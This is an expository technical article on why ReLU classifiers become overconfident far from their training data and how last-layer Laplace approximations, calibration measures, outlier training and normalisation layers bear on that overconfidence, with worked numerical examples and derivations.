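# Last-layer Laplace approximations and the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data

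## Confidence, calibration and inputs far from the training data

A last-layer Laplace approximation adds a measure of uncertainty to a trained neural network. It leaves the earlier layers unchanged and replaces each weight in the final layer with a Gaussian distribution over values. Much of the interest in the method comes from a defect of ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the probability of some class towards one, even though the result is far from any training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved for two classes, using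 a standard approximation, that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights keeps this probability from approaching one as the input is scaled up.

"Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks" describes the result of using a Bayesian approximation on a ReLU network as "a calibrated uncertainty". That phrase can refer to several properties, and a classifier can have one without another.

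### From logits to confidence

The final layer of a classifier outputs raw numbers called logits. With two classes one logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into the probability of class 1. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 6 gives 0.998. With K classes the network outputs K logits, and the softmax function divides the exponential of each by the sum of all the exponentials:

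p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves them unchanged, while doubling all three raises the largest probability to 0.87. The confidence of a prediction is the largest class probability. With K classes, its minimum is 1/K, reached when all classes are equally probable. For two classes, confidence equals σ(|z|) and its minimum is 0.5.

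Training adjusts the weights, written together as θ, to lower the cross-entropy loss: for each training example, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, summed over the examples. Many training procedures add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. The penalty has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that, before any data arrive, each weight has a zero-mean Gaussian distribution with variance σ0², the prior variance. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a weight setting in the light of the data D, known as its posterior probability:

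−log p(θ | D) = −Σ log p(y_i | x_i, θ) + ‖θ‖² / (2σ0²) + constant

The sum is the cross-entropy loss and the squared term is the weight decay, so a small prior variance means a strong penalty. The weights that minimise the total are the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. An ordinary trained network makes all its predictions from this single set of weights, or from the approximation to it that training reached.

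### Calibration on familiar data

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency with which it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a simple illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. Formally,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

where the probability runs over inputs and labels from one fixed distribution. This is the "top-label" version, which concerns only the most probable class. A stricter version asks the same of every class probability.

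The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of test predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Suppose a classifier makes 80 predictions with confidence 0.95, of which 72 are right, and 20 with confidence 0.60, of which 14 are right. The gaps are 0.05 (too confident) and 0.10 (not confident enough), so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The estimate depends on the choice of bins and can be strongly biased. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. With ten equally common classes, a model that assigns probability 0.1 to every class on every input and always predicts the same class has 10% accuracy and an ECE of zero.

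Guo and colleagues found large gaps between confidence and accuracy in the networks of their day. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and smaller design. In their account, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing so. Weaker weight decay was associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim to have established causes. They reduced the miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T fitted on held-out data. This lowered the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3% without changing any predicted class.

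Later image models need the repair less. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 of them and found the most recent designs among the best calibrated, so an accurate modern network is not necessarily badly overconfident on data like its training data. But calibration in this sense does not constrain a network's confidence on inputs that the distribution never produces. A network could have an ECE of zero across all the photographs it will ever receive and still assign a probability of one to some class for every other input.

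### Unfamiliar inputs close to the data

An out-of-distribution input comes from outside the distribution that produced the training data. Some of these inputs, such as a blurred photograph of a dog, still have a correct label among the K classes, so accuracy and calibration can still be measured. Minderer and colleagues tested their models on artificially corrupted photographs and found that calibration error generally rose with the severity of the corruption, though more slowly for the newest designs. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that older models became worse calibrated under such shifts, while current models had lower calibration error under them than on familiar images.

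Researchers disagree somewhat about how far good calibration on familiar data carries over to shifted data. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it a weak predictor of behaviour under shift. Minderer and colleagues found that the architectures best calibrated on familiar images were also the best calibrated on a range of shifted ones. The two claims are compatible if comparing different architectures is kept separate from adding a correction to a given network. A temperature fitted on familiar data corrects the scale of confidence on that data, but the fit uses no other data.

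Other unfamiliar inputs have no correct label. If a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a photograph of a house number, any label it gives will be wrong, so there is no sensible accuracy for its confidence to match. The usual requirement is therefore that confidence should be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

Researchers use two numbers to check whether a network is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a dataset. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. An AUROC of 100% is perfect separation, 50% is chance, and a value below 50% means that unfamiliar inputs tend to receive higher confidence than familiar ones. If three familiar inputs receive confidences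 of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 and three unfamiliar ones receive 0.92, 0.85 and 0.80, the familiar input has the higher confidence in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. The MMC on the unfamiliar inputs is still 0.86. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it can be high even when every confidence is too high.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then fed it random Gaussian noise. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%, where an even spread over the ten digits would have given 10%. Its confidence on real digits was generally higher still, so confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. They concluded that softmax probabilities are poor direct measures of confidence but useful for ranking. *Understanding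 Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports similar ranking results from three studies of networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested against SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Plain softmax confidence gave AUROCs between 89.9% and 91.8%.

Inputs that resemble the training data can be harder to separate from it. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text. On tweets, its mean confidence was 81% and the AUROC was 80%. On weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire, mean confidence was 93% and the AUROC was only 61%. The high confidence on weblogs may be partly justified, since the same part-of-speech labels apply there.

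### Inputs far out along a ray

In the theorem of Hein and colleagues, "far from the data" means the limit as an input x is multiplied by an ever larger factor δ, so that δx moves away from the origin along a straight ray. Photographs cannot approach this limit because their pixel values lie in a fixed range, and Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. If the range is 0 to 1, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the all-white image, which is the farthest from the origin, is only about 55 units away. An image of uniform random noise lies at about 32 units. Multiplied by 2,000, as in one test by Kristiadi and colleagues, it lies at about 64,000, more than a thousand times as far out as any image in the original range. Unbounded inputs are easier to find in other kinds of data. For example, if someone enters a row of lengths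 in millimetres where the training data used metres, every feature in that row grows by a factor of 1,000.

Hein and colleagues ask for uniform confidence far from the training data, 1/K for each of K classes, because a classifier has no basis for preferring any class where it has had no data. With ten classes the target is 0.1, and a limit of 0.9 is almost as far from it as a limit of 1. They show that a radial basis function network can achieve this, because its logits are sums of terms that shrink to zero with distance from the training points, so all the logits are nearly equal far away.

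Calibration does not imply that a classifier should give every class equal probability far from the training data, so that norm needs a separate argument. It also isn't always right. Suppose a classifier learns from temperatures between −20 and 20 °C whether water at ordinary pressure is above its freezing point. It should be more certain at 2,000 °C than at 20 °C, and a confidence of one half would be absurd. The argument for equal probabilities depends on not knowing whether the pattern in the training data continues, which is the normal situation with images and most other complicated inputs.

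A network can separate familiar images from one unfamiliar dataset and still be overconfident far from its training data. In experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, an 18-layer ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean maximum confidence (MMC) of 97.1% on CIFAR-10 test images and 62.5% on images of house numbers. Its AUROC for separating the two was 95.8%, which is good by ordinary standards. On noise images multiplied by 2,000, its MMC was 98.7% and its AUROC was 10.9%, so it was usually more confident on the scaled noise than on the test images. Temperature scaling lowered its MMC on the noise only to 98.4%.

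Conversely, a model can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs and become uniform far from the training data, yet be badly calibrated on familiar data, where calibration has a clear meaning. An example is a two-class model that is right 95% of the time on familiar data with a confidence of only 0.70, and whose confidence drops to 0.60 on unfamiliar photographs and 0.50 far away. A constant model that outputs 0.1 for each of ten classes is calibrated on familiar data and uniform far away, but its confidence can't be used to tell whether an input is familiar.

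### Averaging over plausible weights

A finite training set rarely singles out one setting of the weights. Many settings fit it about equally well, and they can disagree about a new input. A Bayesian prediction takes this into account by averaging the predicted probability over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y = 1 | x, D) = ∫ σ(f_θ(x)) p(θ | D) dθ

Here f_θ(x) is the network's logit for input x with weights θ; for K classes, the softmax replaces the sigmoid. Suppose three settings of the weights are equally plausible and give logits of 2.5, 2 and 1.5. The average probability is 0.87, close to the 0.88 from the middle setting alone. If the logits are instead 6, 2 and −2, the middle setting still gives 0.88, but the average probability falls to 0.67. The average logit is 2 in both cases, so the lower confidence comes entirely from the wider spread of the logits.

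Low confidence can therefore have two sources. If every plausible setting gives a probability of 0.5, the labels are noisy, meaning that identical-looking inputs have different labels, and more examples of the same kind would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty. If half of the settings give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but the cause is a shortage of data, which more examples could fix. This is epistemic uncertainty. A standard way to separate the two is to take the entropy of the averaged prediction (a measure of its spread) and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the noisy-label case both are 1 bit, so the difference is zero. In the limited-data case the individual predictions have an entropy of only 0.08 bits each, which leaves 0.92 bits of disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split is a modelling convention, since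 the same variability can count as noise under one choice of features and as missing knowledge under another.

A MAP estimate is a single setting of the weights, so it does not average over the differing predictions of other plausible settings. Kristiadi and colleagues regard the lack of averaging as the main cause of overconfidence far from the training data. The average is an integral with no closed form, even for a linear classifier, so any practical remedy needs a tractable distribution over the weights and an approximation to the integral.

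## Why ReLU classifiers become certain far from the data

The overconfidence that averaging over weights should correct comes from the geometry of ReLU networks. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on each. Some of these regions extend to infinity. The function stays affine however far an input moves within one of them, so the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to distance, and the softmax turns large gaps into near certainty.

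### One affine function per region

Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a vector of offsets and applies max(0, z) to every entry. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on, in which case it passes z along, or off, in which case it outputs 0. While this on/off pattern stays the same, the ReLU step of a layer amounts to multiplication by a fixed diagonal matrix, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The whole network then collapses into a product of fixed matrices plus some constants:

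z(x) = Vx + a

The matrix V has one row v_k for each class k, and a holds one constant a_k for each class.

Inputs with the same activation pattern form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides, because each unit contributes one linear inequality. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Hein and colleagues point out that convolutional layers, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling preserve this structure. Leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, also preserve it.

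The consequences appear even in a small network with one input x, no offsets, and two hidden units that output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its training set has n points at x = 1, 90% of them from class 1, and n points at x = −1, 90% of them from class 0. At x = 1 the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the logit equals the first unit's final-layer weight. Without weight decay, the loss is lowest when the sigmoid of that weight equals the observed frequency of 0.9, which gives a weight of ln 9, or about 2.20. By symmetry, the other weight is −ln 9.

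The network has two regions, the positive and the negative half-line, and its logit is x ln 9 on both. At x = δ the odds in favour of class 1 are therefore 9^δ:

| Input δ | Logit | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 10.99 | 59,049 to 1 | 0.99998 |

This network is perfectly calibrated at both places where it has training data. The figure of 0.99998 at x = 5 comes entirely from extending a straight line, with no training point to support it.

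### Every ray ends in one region

Larger networks have many regions, and an input x may cross several of them as a growing factor δ moves it outwards along a ray. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Formally, for every x there is a factor δ0 and a region that contains δx for all δ ≥ δ0 (Hein and colleagues, Lemma 3.1).

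Beyond δ0 each logit is a straight line in δ, with slope ⟨v_k, x⟩ and intercept a_k. Let k* be the class whose line is steepest, and let g_l = ⟨v_k* − v_l, x⟩ be the difference between its slope and that of class l. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the exponential of the leading logit gives

p_k*(δx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−δ g_l + a_l − a_k*)), summed over all classes l other than k*.

If every g_l is positive, every exponential shrinks to zero as δ grows, whatever the intercepts are, so the probability of class k* tends to one.

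Theorem 3.1 of the same paper gives the conditions under which the slope differences are positive. If no region's matrix V contains two identical rows, then for almost any x there is a class whose probability at δx tends to one as the factor δ goes to infinity.

The condition rules out identical rows because they would keep the gap between two classes' logits constant throughout the region. If those two classes also had the highest logits, neither class's probability would approach one, however far the input moved within the region. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless the network's output is constant. A violation would exempt only the inputs in that region from the result.

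However, the logits are constant in any region where all the units in one layer are off, and every row of V is zero there. Without its second hidden unit, the example network would have a logit of 0, and so a confidence of 0.5, for all negative inputs. An unbounded region of this kind is much less likely in a wide network, whose units have weights pointing in many directions.

The result holds for "almost any x" rather than every x because two different rows can still give the same slope for a particular input, when ⟨v_k − v_l, x⟩ = 0. For each pair of differing rows in each region, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a plane through the origin, which has no volume. There are finitely many such planes, so an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on one.

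The proof doesn't depend on training, so the result also applies to a network with random weights. It doesn't show how far out confidence becomes extreme, but this can happen at quite modest distances. In the example network, confidence reaches 99.9% at δ = 3.14. For real networks, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor that brought confidence to 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

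### Temperature scaling and abstention

Temperature scaling divides every slope difference by the temperature T. The differences remain positive, so confidence still approaches one, but it reaches a given level T times farther out. With T = 2, the example network reaches a confidence of 0.988 at x = 4 instead of x = 2. Scaling also makes the network underconfident where it was well calibrated. At x = 1, its confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.75, although it is still right nine times in ten.

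A reject option, which makes the classifier abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, does even worse. With a threshold of 0.95, the example network abstains on all its training points but classifies every input beyond x = 1.34.

Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques which operate on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs, which is slightly too strong. The raw logit at x = 5 is five times as large as any logit on the training set, so a rule that flags unusually large logits would detect this input. Their argument does hold against any rule that treats high confidence as a sign of a familiar input, which is how people normally use confidence. They also conclude that the problem requires a change of architecture, but this assumes a single setting of the weights, and Kristiadi and colleagues drop that assumption.

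### A classifier whose confidence fades with distance

In a radial basis function (RBF) network, which does become uniform far away, the logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points x_l:

z_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ ‖x − x_l‖²)

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point, and let A be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their coefficients c. No two logits can then differ by more than A exp(−γr²). Hein and colleagues use this bound to show that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K whenever

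r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to put every probability between 0.09 and 0.11. The theorem gives an explicit distance and covers all directions, with no exceptions for ties.

An RBF classifier for the example data needs two bumps of opposite sign, at 1 and −1. With γ = 1 and the bumps scaled so that its confidence is 0.900 at x = 1, its confidence falls to 0.695 at x = 2 and 0.500 at x = 5. The data and the loss are the same as before, so the ReLU network's certainty at x = 5 comes from its architecture. Hein and colleagues called obtaining a comparable guarantee of low confidence far from the data for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

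### Training on noise images

In the same paper, Hein and colleagues proposed changing the training to reduce this overconfidence. Their method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalizes the network's highest log-probability on them. This penalty is smallest when all the classes are equally probable. Half of the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and the rest are uniform noise. Hein and colleagues smoothed both kinds and then stretched their contrast back to the full range.

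Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) adds a search for the alteration to each noise image that most raises the network's confidence, and applies the penalty to the altered image. The search takes 40 steps of gradient ascent and can change each pixel value by at most 0.3. The table gives the mean maximum confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from a stronger search of 200 steps.

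| Test images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise after the search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Neither method reduced accuracy: the test error was 8.87% with standard training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET. Confidence fell to the minimum for ten classes on plain noise, and it also fell a lot on house numbers. It did not change on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10. The CEDA network also remained almost certain about noise images that the search had altered, although these were close to the sampled noise on which its confidence was low.

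Training can push the overconfidence farther away without removing it, because all three networks are ReLU networks and the theorem applies to them far out along a ray. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15 on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed a similar scheme at the same time, called Outlier Exposure, which uses large collections of real images instead of noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which the confidence of a network trained this way falls outside the data but becomes high again farther out. Later researchers still trained on unfamiliar inputs but added a way to control the limiting confidence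 far from the data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues do this by adding a class for unfamiliar inputs.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, derived the CEDA and Outlier Exposure losses as a special case of a probabilistic model with two sources of inputs, familiar and unfamiliar. In the full model, the prediction is a weighted average of the network's softmax and equal probabilities:

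p_k(x) = w(x) · softmax_k(x) + (1 − w(x)) / K

The weight w(x) is the probability that x is familiar. It comes from two Gaussian mixtures, one fitted to the training images and one to a large collection of other images. If every Gaussian in the "unfamiliar" mixture is wider than every Gaussian in the "familiar" one, the familiar density shrinks faster with distance. Then w(x) tends to zero and every class probability tends to 1/K, even though the ReLU network's logits still grow without limit. Averaging with equal probabilities does not change which class ranks first, so accuracy is unaffected. The method requires a separate model of the input distribution, which an ordinary classifier does not need.

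### Inputs with a fixed range

The theorem does not apply to images because their pixel values have a fixed range, but networks can still be overconfident on them. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment and then projected the scaled noise images back into the valid range. Networks with standard training assigned a confidence above 95% to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images. At the median scaling factor for SVHN, the projection sets about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum, which leaves an almost blank white image. With ACET, the share of overconfident images fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but only to 50.2% on SVHN.

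More realistic changes to high-dimensional inputs can instead make a network less confident. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses the limits of extrapolation, citing earlier work by Kang and colleagues on eight collections of shifted data. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended towards the constant that minimises the average training loss. With the cross-entropy loss, this constant prediction is the set of class frequencies in the training data, so it is uniform when the classes are balanced. This finding is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a limit that these inputs come nowhere near, but it makes the theorem a poor guide to how confidence changes over the distances that ordinary photographs cover.

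### Smooth activation functions

Many current networks, especially transformers, use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below it. A GELU network is not affine on any region, so the proof of Hein and colleagues does not cover it. Rocha and colleagues warn against extending results about ReLU by intuition. They fitted small GELU networks to the curve x² between −3 and 3, and 14 out of 15 grew roughly linearly in both directions outside that range, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other. In one network with 64 hidden units, 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some units grew on each side. The one exception among the 15 networks had only positive input weights and levelled off on the left.

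For classifiers, a short derivation gives the conclusion. In Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, one of the preliminary results is that GELU(δt)/δ tends to ReLU(t) as δ grows. In fact the two functions never differ by more than about 0.17. Take a GELU network without normalisation layers, and compare it with a ReLU network that has the same weights and no offsets. Each layer adds at most a fixed error and passes on at most a fixed multiple of the error it receives, so the logits of the two networks differ by a bounded amount over the whole input space. Without offsets, the ReLU network's logits are exactly proportional to δ, and therefore

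z(δx) = δ z⁰(x) + (an error that stays bounded as δ grows),

where z⁰ denotes the logits of the ReLU network. If one class has the largest entry in z⁰(x), its lead grows in proportion to δ and its probability tends to one. A tie for the lead is the exception. All the entries are zero, for instance, on the side where the units of the comparison network are all off, which is the classification counterpart of the levelling-off that Rocha and colleagues observed. The same derivation works for Swish, another common smooth function, but not for sigmoid or tanh units. Those have bounded outputs, so they keep the logits bounded too.

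### Normalisation layers

Batch normalisation standardises each feature during training using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. At test time it uses stored values for both, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another. This is an affine operation, so the theorem still holds. Rashid and colleagues also warn that batch normalisation bounds the logits on the training set but not on inputs far from it.

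Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation across the features of the single input in front of it. If all the features grow by the same factor, the mean and the standard deviation grow with them, and the result does not change. Suppose that the layer stands directly before the classifier and, for simplicity, has no learned rescaling. The m features that it passes on then form a vector of length at most √m. With final weights w_k and offsets b_k, the gap between two logits satisfies

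|z_k − z_l| ≤ √m ‖w_k − w_l‖ + |b_k − b_l|

for every possible input. A confidence that tends to one requires an infinite gap, as Rashid and colleagues prove, so the argument of Hein and colleagues breaks down at this point.

The bound may still permit extreme confidence. With 768 features, a weight difference of length 1 and equal offsets, the gap can reach 27.7, which for two classes means a confidence of about 1 − 10^−12. Layer normalisation also does not make confidence fall with distance. In the example network, it turns the features (x, 0) into (1, −1) for every positive x. Final weights of ½ ln 9 and −½ ln 9 then fit the training data exactly as well as before, and the confidence is 0.900 at x = 1, 5 and 5,000.

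Ziomek and colleagues proved a related result for regression, in the limit of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. For fully connected ReLU networks without layer normalisation, at least one training set makes the expected output grow without bound. A single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set. They also proved that no such bound holds for all the weight settings that minimise the training loss, so their guarantee depends on which minimum gradient descent finds. In their view, a bounded prediction is not necessarily correct, because some data continue a linear trend.

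Whether the theorem applies to a current image classifier therefore depends largely on its last few layers. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) compares official PyTorch implementations and reports that ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer apply layer normalisation immediately before the output layer, while ResNet, RegNet and EfficientNet usually do not. The theorem fully covers a standard ResNet with ReLU units and batch normalisation, but the logits of a standard Vision Transformer are bounded for any input.

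Medical records, whose values have no fixed range, unlike those of pixels, provide some evidence that architectures differ. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, trained classifiers to predict deaths in intensive care on one hospital database and tested whether they could recognise patients from another. With MIMIC-IV as the training database, a plain fully connected network and a ResNet with batch normalisation were often more confident about the unfamiliar patients than about familiar ones, so ranking by softmax confidence did worse than chance. For a transformer, every detection method they tried did better than chance. They attribute this to attention, which relates the input features to one another. However, transformers normally also contain layer normalisation, and the comparison did not separate its effect from that of attention.

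## How a Laplace approximation over the last layer works

In a last-layer Laplace approximation, the earlier layers are frozen, so they act as a fixed function φ that maps an input x to d features. With two classes, the logit is wᵀφ(x), and the model is a logistic regression on those features in which only the weight vector w is uncertain. The method approximates the posterior over w with a Gaussian centred on the trained value of w.

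### From the log posterior to a covariance matrix

Write φ_i for the features of training point i, y_i for its label (0 or 1) and p_i = σ(wᵀφ_i) for the predicted probability of class 1. The negative log posterior is, up to a constant,

L(w) = ℓ_1(w) + … + ℓ_n(w) + ‖w‖² / (2σ0²),

where ℓ_i is the cross-entropy loss on point i. Differentiating ℓ_i once with respect to w gives (p_i − y_i)φ_i, and differentiating again gives p_i(1 − p_i)φ_iφ_iᵀ, a d × d matrix. The curvature of the whole loss is therefore

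H = p_1(1 − p_1) φ_1φ_1ᵀ + … + p_n(1 − p_n) φ_nφ_nᵀ,

and the prior adds I/σ0², where I is the identity matrix. At the MAP estimate μ the first derivative of L is zero, so a second-order expansion has no linear term:

L(w) ≈ L(μ) + ½ (w − μ)ᵀ (I/σ0² + H) (w − μ)

The posterior density is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian. Its mean is μ and its covariance is

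Σ = (I/σ0² + H)⁻¹.

Each training point narrows the posterior along its feature vector, with a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. For points with similar features, one point on the decision boundary therefore adds as much curvature to the log posterior as about 250 points that the network classifies with near certainty.

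In the example network from the previous section, the features are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. The confidence is 0.9 at both locations, so p(1 − p) is 0.09. With n points at each, H is diagonal, with an entry of 0.09n for each weight. If the prior is nearly flat, so that 1/σ0² is negligible, the variance of each weight is 1/(0.09n). For n = 10 this is 1.11, and for n = 1,000 it is 0.0111.

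The trained weight for x = 1 is 2.20 in both cases. Weights within two standard deviations of it correspond to probabilities from 0.52 to 0.99 with ten points, and from 0.88 to 0.92 with a thousand.

This example is simple enough that we can compare the Gaussian with the exact posterior. Under a flat prior and with n = 10, the exact posterior of the weight has a long tail towards large values, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.33. The Gaussian has a mean of 2.20 and a standard deviation of 1.05. With n = 1,000, the two agree to within 0.3%.

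### One peak, given the features

A single Gaussian is a poor substitute for a posterior with several peaks. The last layer cannot have more than one, because in any direction u the curvature of L is

‖u‖²/σ0² + p_1(1 − p_1)(φ_1ᵀu)² + … + p_n(1 − p_n)(φ_nᵀu)².

At every value of w, the first term is positive and the others are nonnegative, so the log posterior is strictly concave and has exactly one maximum. The prior is necessary for this. Without it, there is no maximum when the features separate the two classes perfectly, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as w grows.

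Gillis and Trappenberg's survey lists the assumption of a single-peaked Gaussian posterior as a limitation of last-layer Laplace. With the features fixed, the posterior over the last layer provably has a single peak, so only its Gaussian shape is assumed. The criticism does apply to the posterior over the whole network, which has many peaks because swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 512 different units can be ordered in more than 10^1166 ways, and each ordering gives a peak of the same height.

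ReLU units also have a continuous symmetry. Let the first unit of the example network output ReLU(ux), and let v be its weight in the final layer. For positive u, the logit at x = 1 is uv, so u = 1 and v = 2.20 fit the data as well as u = 2 and v = 1.10. The loss is constant along the curve uv = 2.20. The loss's curvature matrix at any point on this curve is singular, meaning it has no inverse, so without a prior there is no Laplace covariance. With a prior the inverse exists, but the prior alone determines the variance in the flat direction. Freezing u at 1 removes the flat direction.

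In *Laplace Redux* (2021), Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues describe a further difficulty with whole networks, which is that the curvature of the negative log-likelihood can be positive in some directions and negative in others. The usual substitute for its Hessian is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights and is never negative in any direction. The logits are linear in the last layer's weights, so for that layer these second derivatives are zero, the two matrices are equal, and linearising the network is exact.

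Some flat directions remain even in the last layer. Two features may be proportional to each other on every training point, a unit may be off for all of them, or there may be more features than points. In each case some direction u satisfies φ_iᵀu = 0 for every training point, and the posterior variance along u is the prior variance σ0². The variance along u has no effect on a new input whose features are a linear combination of the training features, but if an input's features point partly along u, its predictive variance depends directly on the prior.

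The derivation also requires μ to be the exact maximum. Training usually stops short of it, and Kristiadi and colleagues point out that practitioners often tune σ0² after training, separately from the weight decay. The trained weights are then not the maximum under the new prior, so the linear term of the expansion does not vanish. Retraining only the last layer under the new prior would find the new maximum, and this is a convex problem.

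### From Gaussian weights to a probability

For a new input with features φ, the logit wᵀφ is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian, with mean m = μᵀφ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The integral for the prediction reduces to the average of the sigmoid over this one-dimensional Gaussian.

The probit approximation, which Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen used in 1990 and MacKay in 1992, makes the integral solvable by replacing the sigmoid σ(a) with Φ(√(π/8) a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The two curves have the same slope at zero and never differ by more than 0.018.

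The value Φ(√(π/8) a) is the probability that a Gaussian variable e, with mean 0 and variance 8/π, falls below a. When a is itself Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the difference e − a has mean −m and variance 8/π + v. The probability that this difference is negative is Φ(m / √(8/π + v)). Replacing Φ with the sigmoid again gives

p(y = 1 | x, D) ≈ σ(z(x)), where z(x) = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

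The formula resembles temperature scaling, except that each input has its own temperature, which rises with the variance of its logit. Because the temperatures differ between inputs, the formula can change how inputs rank by two-class confidence, which a single temperature cannot do.

In the example network with n = 10, the temperature at x = 1 is 1.20, which lowers the logit from 2.20 to 1.83 and the confidence from 0.900 to 0.862. Numerical integration of the sigmoid over the same Gaussian gives 0.863, so the probit formula is accurate here. The average over the exact posterior is 0.900. Nearly all of the error therefore comes from replacing a skewed posterior with a symmetric Gaussian, which makes the network slightly underconfident where it has data. With n = 1,000, all three calculations give 0.900.

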